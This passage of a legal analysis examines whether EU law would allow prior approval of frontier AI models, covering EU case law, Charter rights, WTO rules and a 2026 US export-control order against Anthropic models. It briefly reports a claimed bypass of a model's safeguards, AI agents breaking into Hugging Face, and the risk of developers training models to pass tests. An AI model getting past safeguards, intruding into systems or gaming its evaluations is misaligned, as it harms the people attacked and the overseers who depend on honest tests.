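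The Court relaxed this limit in 2014. After the financial crisis, legislators had let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issue emergency bans on short selling, in which traders sell shares they don't own, hoping the price will fall. The United Kingdom sued again. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) lists *Meroni*, Article 114 and the treaty rules on delegated and implementing acts among the issues in the case.

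The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld ESMA's power because of the limits described in the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability with cross-border implications, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult the board that monitors risks to the whole financial system, notify national authorities and review each ban at least every three months.

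The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had recommended annulling the power because, in his view, it went beyond harmonisation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament*, 2013). *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* criticised the judgment for being brief and not fully engaging with his arguments. Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) noted that the Court had to stress how narrow the power was to uphold it. Two of the chambers' barristers had represented the losing side, but the observation is fair.

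An AI agency could probably have a similar emergency power. For instance, legislators might let it suspend a release for three months if it found a serious cross-border danger and had consulted independent scientists. A power to ban any model the agency considered undesirable would be unlawful.

For ordinary approvals, the legally safest arrangement would be the one used for medicines, in which an agency gives an opinion and the Commission decides. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issues certificates itself, but it applies detailed specifications, whereas an AI agency would have to judge how much risk of a chemical attack is acceptable, which is largely a political choice. *Meroni* still limits the delegation of such choices to agencies. In *Commission v SRB* (2024), about the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Court held that an agency's plan for the bank had binding effect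 only because the Commission had endorsed it.

### What an approval procedure must offer

In *Alliance for Natural Health*, trade associations and retailers challenged an EU law on food supplements. From August 2005, the law allowed companies to sell a supplement only if its vitamins and minerals were on an approved list. The challengers objected that it banned substances that had been sold for years without any evidence of harm.

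The Court upheld the ban. It gives legislators wide discretion over complex political and scientific questions, and annuls a measure as disproportionate only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. The challengers had suggested banning only the substances known to be dangerous. The Court replied that a new substance could then go on sale before any scientist had assessed it. New AI models can go on sale in the same way under the present rules, so the Court's reply is probably the best argument that requiring approval would be proportionate.

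But the Court also held that a ban of this kind must come with a way to get a product approved. The Court's requirements would apply to models roughly as follows.

| Requirement | Design that would probably survive | Design that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| A binding, generally applicable act must provide for the procedure | The AI Act explains how to apply and what the developer must show | Officials apply an unpublished framework |
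| Applicants must be able to get a decision within a reasonable time | Each stage has a deadline, and officials can stop the clock only for stated reasons | Officials can keep asking questions indefinitely |
| The authority may refuse only after a full assessment based on the most reliable data and latest research | Experts examine the developer's evidence, test the model and explain their remaining doubts | The authority refuses because it has too few staff to examine the application |
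| The applicant must be able to challenge a refusal in court | The authority gives a reasoned decision | The application lapses without a decision |

The Court said that deadlines for the early stage of the food procedure would have been desirable, but it did not annul the law for lacking them. It left the Commission to make sure that the stage ran properly. Courts might therefore uphold a flawed approval law but annul individual refusals made under it.

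The assessment requirement would cause the most difficulty. The authority would not have to prove that a model was dangerous, because the Court accepted that legislators could keep substances off the market until scientists had adequate data about them. But if tests for AI models were so poor that no developer could ever satisfy the authority, the procedure would in effect be a ban. Legislators would then have to defend a ban on all advanced models, which would be much harder while milder options, such as release to a few customers, were available. The law would therefore be easier to defend in court if it allowed conditional approval.

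Time would also be a problem. Under the smoke regulation, the food authority had six months to give its opinion and the Commission another three to draft a decision. On that timetable, a developer that applied on 15 June 2027 would wait until 15 March 2028 for a draft. A faster procedure would need more staff. If ten companies each submitted two models a year, the 36 officials in the AI Office's safety unit could spend an average of only 1.8 person-years on each, even if they did nothing else, compared with about 33 person-years for the European review of the Boeing 737 MAX.

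Legislators could make approvals expire. Authorisations for smoke flavourings lasted ten years, after which companies had to apply for renewal. In 2024 the EU decided not to renew the authorisations for eight flavourings, because its food authority had confirmed or could not rule out that they damage DNA. For a model, two years might be more suitable. When the approval expired, the developer would have to justify the model again, whereas an authority generally has to give reasons for doubt to withdraw a permanent approval.

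### The rights of developers, researchers and users

Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on most rights if a law provides for them, they respect the essence of the right, and they are necessary and proportionate to a genuine public aim. A developer would probably first invoke Article 16, the freedom to conduct a business. This is a weak objection to approval as such, because the Court held in the food supplements case that protecting health justified the restriction in that case, and that companies have no property right in their market share.

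Article 11, on freedom of expression and information, could be more troublesome. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech under US law but argues that any licensing scheme should protect speech anyway. Such protections would be sensible in Europe too, where the Court of Justice has not decided whether weights are expression either. Even if they are not, users could object because they use models to find information and to write.

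European human rights law allows governments to restrict publications in advance, but the European Court of Human Rights requires "the most careful scrutiny" of such restraints. In *Ekin v France* (2001), it ruled against a French power to ban foreign publications, partly because the power had too few limits. An approval rule confined to a few severe physical harms and cyber-attacks would have a reasonable chance of surviving that scrutiny, but a rule that let officials refuse a model because it spread "harmful narratives" would probably fail. Large-scale manipulation, the fourth risk in the Code of Practice, would therefore be the hardest to include.

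Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research. Researchers use open weights to study how models work, so legislators would be wise to let developers share an unapproved model with qualified researchers under secure conditions. Requiring permission to publish a paper about training methods would be much harder to justify than requiring approval to release a model.

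Under Article 41, the authority would have to hear the developer before refusing approval, give it access to the file and explain the decision. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy in court, but this would be difficult to provide. If the Commission issues an emergency order, a judge can suspend it and the developer can launch, whereas suspending a refusal would still leave the developer without authorisation. If the authority does not answer, the developer must formally call on it to act and wait two months before suing. Fast-track court proceedings would help, but a model might still be obsolete before judgment.

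### Developers outside Europe and world trade rules

Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so an EU approval rule would mainly affect foreign companies. The EU can normally set conditions for selling in its market, even if companies have to meet them elsewhere. In *European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* (2016), companies had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU. The Court held that the EU could ban the sale of cosmetics containing those ingredients if the companies relied on the tests to prove the products were safe for the EU market.

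By the same reasoning, the EU could require evidence about training that took place in California before a model went on sale in Spain. It would have little basis for requiring a licence to train a model that nobody planned to supply or use in Europe.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules might also apply, but it is unclear which. The agreement on technical barriers to trade covers goods. A model accessed through an API looks more like a service, which a different agreement covers, and downloadable weights could arguably be either. Both agreements restrict discrimination against foreign suppliers, though for services this depends partly on what each member has promised. The agreement on technical barriers also forbids regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. The services agreement has exceptions for public order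 and for protecting life and health.

A threshold that applied equally to every developer would be fairly easy to defend, but one that fell just above the largest European model would look like protectionism. So would a rule that accepted test results only from European laboratories when foreign ones were equally good.

A breach of WTO rules would not normally make the law invalid within the EU, because the Court of Justice has generally refused since *Portugal v Council* (1999) to review EU laws against those rules. The risk to the EU would instead be political, since the US government could respond with tariffs if it objected.

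### The American route

In June 2026 the United States showed that a government can stop a model without a law requiring approval. An executive order of 2 June set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued the order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide within hours.

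The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the order probably relied on export control law, which can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had often used such letters for semiconductor sales to China, but had never sent one this broad.

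Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible but sees a gap in it. Export controls clearly cover a model's weights, but Anthropic's customers never received the weights. It is doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access.

The facts were also disputed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber-weapon work. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. No court or independent body resolved the dispute before the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a letter in which the department based its decision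 on the risks the models "now presented".

The order also affected other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing and that the framework is voluntary "in name only". His description seems right, because OpenAI was formally free to refuse but had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

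The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not release it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued for information about it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), on the legal website Lawfare. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approach "opaque, almost vibes-based".

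An EU scheme run this way would fail the first requirement in *Alliance for Natural Health*, because a developer could not find out how to apply or what it had to prove. The EU could still keep specific test questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar approach for the United States, with classified tests but a public threshold so that developers know whether their model is covered.

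Europe could not easily copy the American method either. National authorities apply the EU's own export controls, and in some cases involving weapons they can also require a licence by informing a company directly. But the controls mainly cover goods and technology leaving the EU, so they might stop a French developer from sending a model to another continent but not an American developer from supplying one to France.

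The American government therefore acted much faster than the Commission probably could, but with weaker protection against arbitrary decisions. Conner points out that a government with such a power could approve a favoured company's model and hold back a competitor's. But he still wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president.

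### The dispute over approval

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the most prominent supporters of requiring approval, which his own company would need. In an essay on 10 June, two days before the order against Anthropic, he called for compulsory testing by outside experts. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the four areas he wanted the tests to cover: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to stop or discourage the release of any model whose risks proved unacceptable, as the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reported. He cited aircraft inspection as a precedent.

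Anthropic kept to this position after the order, saying it wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Amodei's proposal is slightly weaker than the rule for medicines, because the government could stop a model only after a finding of unacceptable risk. Whether it amounts to prior authorisation depends on what happens if the testers cannot reach a conclusion.

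*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for approving models in stages, also argues that requiring approval would help governments learn about models. Developers know far more about their models than governments do and have little reason to share bad news, but if they need approval, they have to disclose enough to get it. The proposal recommends three steps before any such scheme begins: improving tests, defining what a model must satisfy before release, and finding better ways to track computing power.

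Critics suspect the companies' motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* made this accusation and compared approval to letting makers of new drugs design the rules for cheaper generic copies.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that can spend tens of millions of euros on training can probably afford safety tests, and a high threshold would exempt smaller companies. But a cautious authority would refuse large open-weight models more often, because their developers can't limit a release to a few customers or withdraw it later. If that happened, approval would favour companies that keep their models closed, even if nobody intended it to.

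The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that governments don't need the power to refuse approval. Anthropic and OpenAI have let an American government centre test models before release since 2024, and the institute fears that officials with a veto would demand political concessions. Events in the United States partly support that fear. A European law could reduce the danger by limiting officials to published safety criteria and letting courts review refusals. But voluntary testing works only while companies cooperate, and the EU waited months for access to Mythos.

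Amodei went further in September. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he asked companies to take enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm that they had. He warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over the internet. Constantin objects that much of Amodei's plan was already binding in the EU. That is true of testing and risk reduction, but the AI Act doesn't require companies to give evaluators desks in their offices, as Amodei proposed, or make developers wait for anyone's confirmation.

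Four days later, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen took up the theme in her annual State of the Union address. She called for pacing the development of the most advanced models because of their disruptive potential, and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Pacing would not necessarily require approval of models, since developers could agree on it among themselves or legislators could impose a fixed waiting period.

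Members of the European Parliament gave her idea a mixed reception. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe. They have a good point about the pace of AI development. An EU approval rule could delay a model's sale in Europe, but its developer could meanwhile sell it in America and use it to build the next one. An attacker in another country could also use the model against a European hospital.

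The point is weaker against approval as a condition of sale. Europe is a large market, and a developer that had to prepare safety evidence for it might find it easier to run the same tests before launching anywhere. It is hard to predict how many developers would do so and how many would launch later in Europe instead. That would depend partly on whether countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom adopted similar rules.
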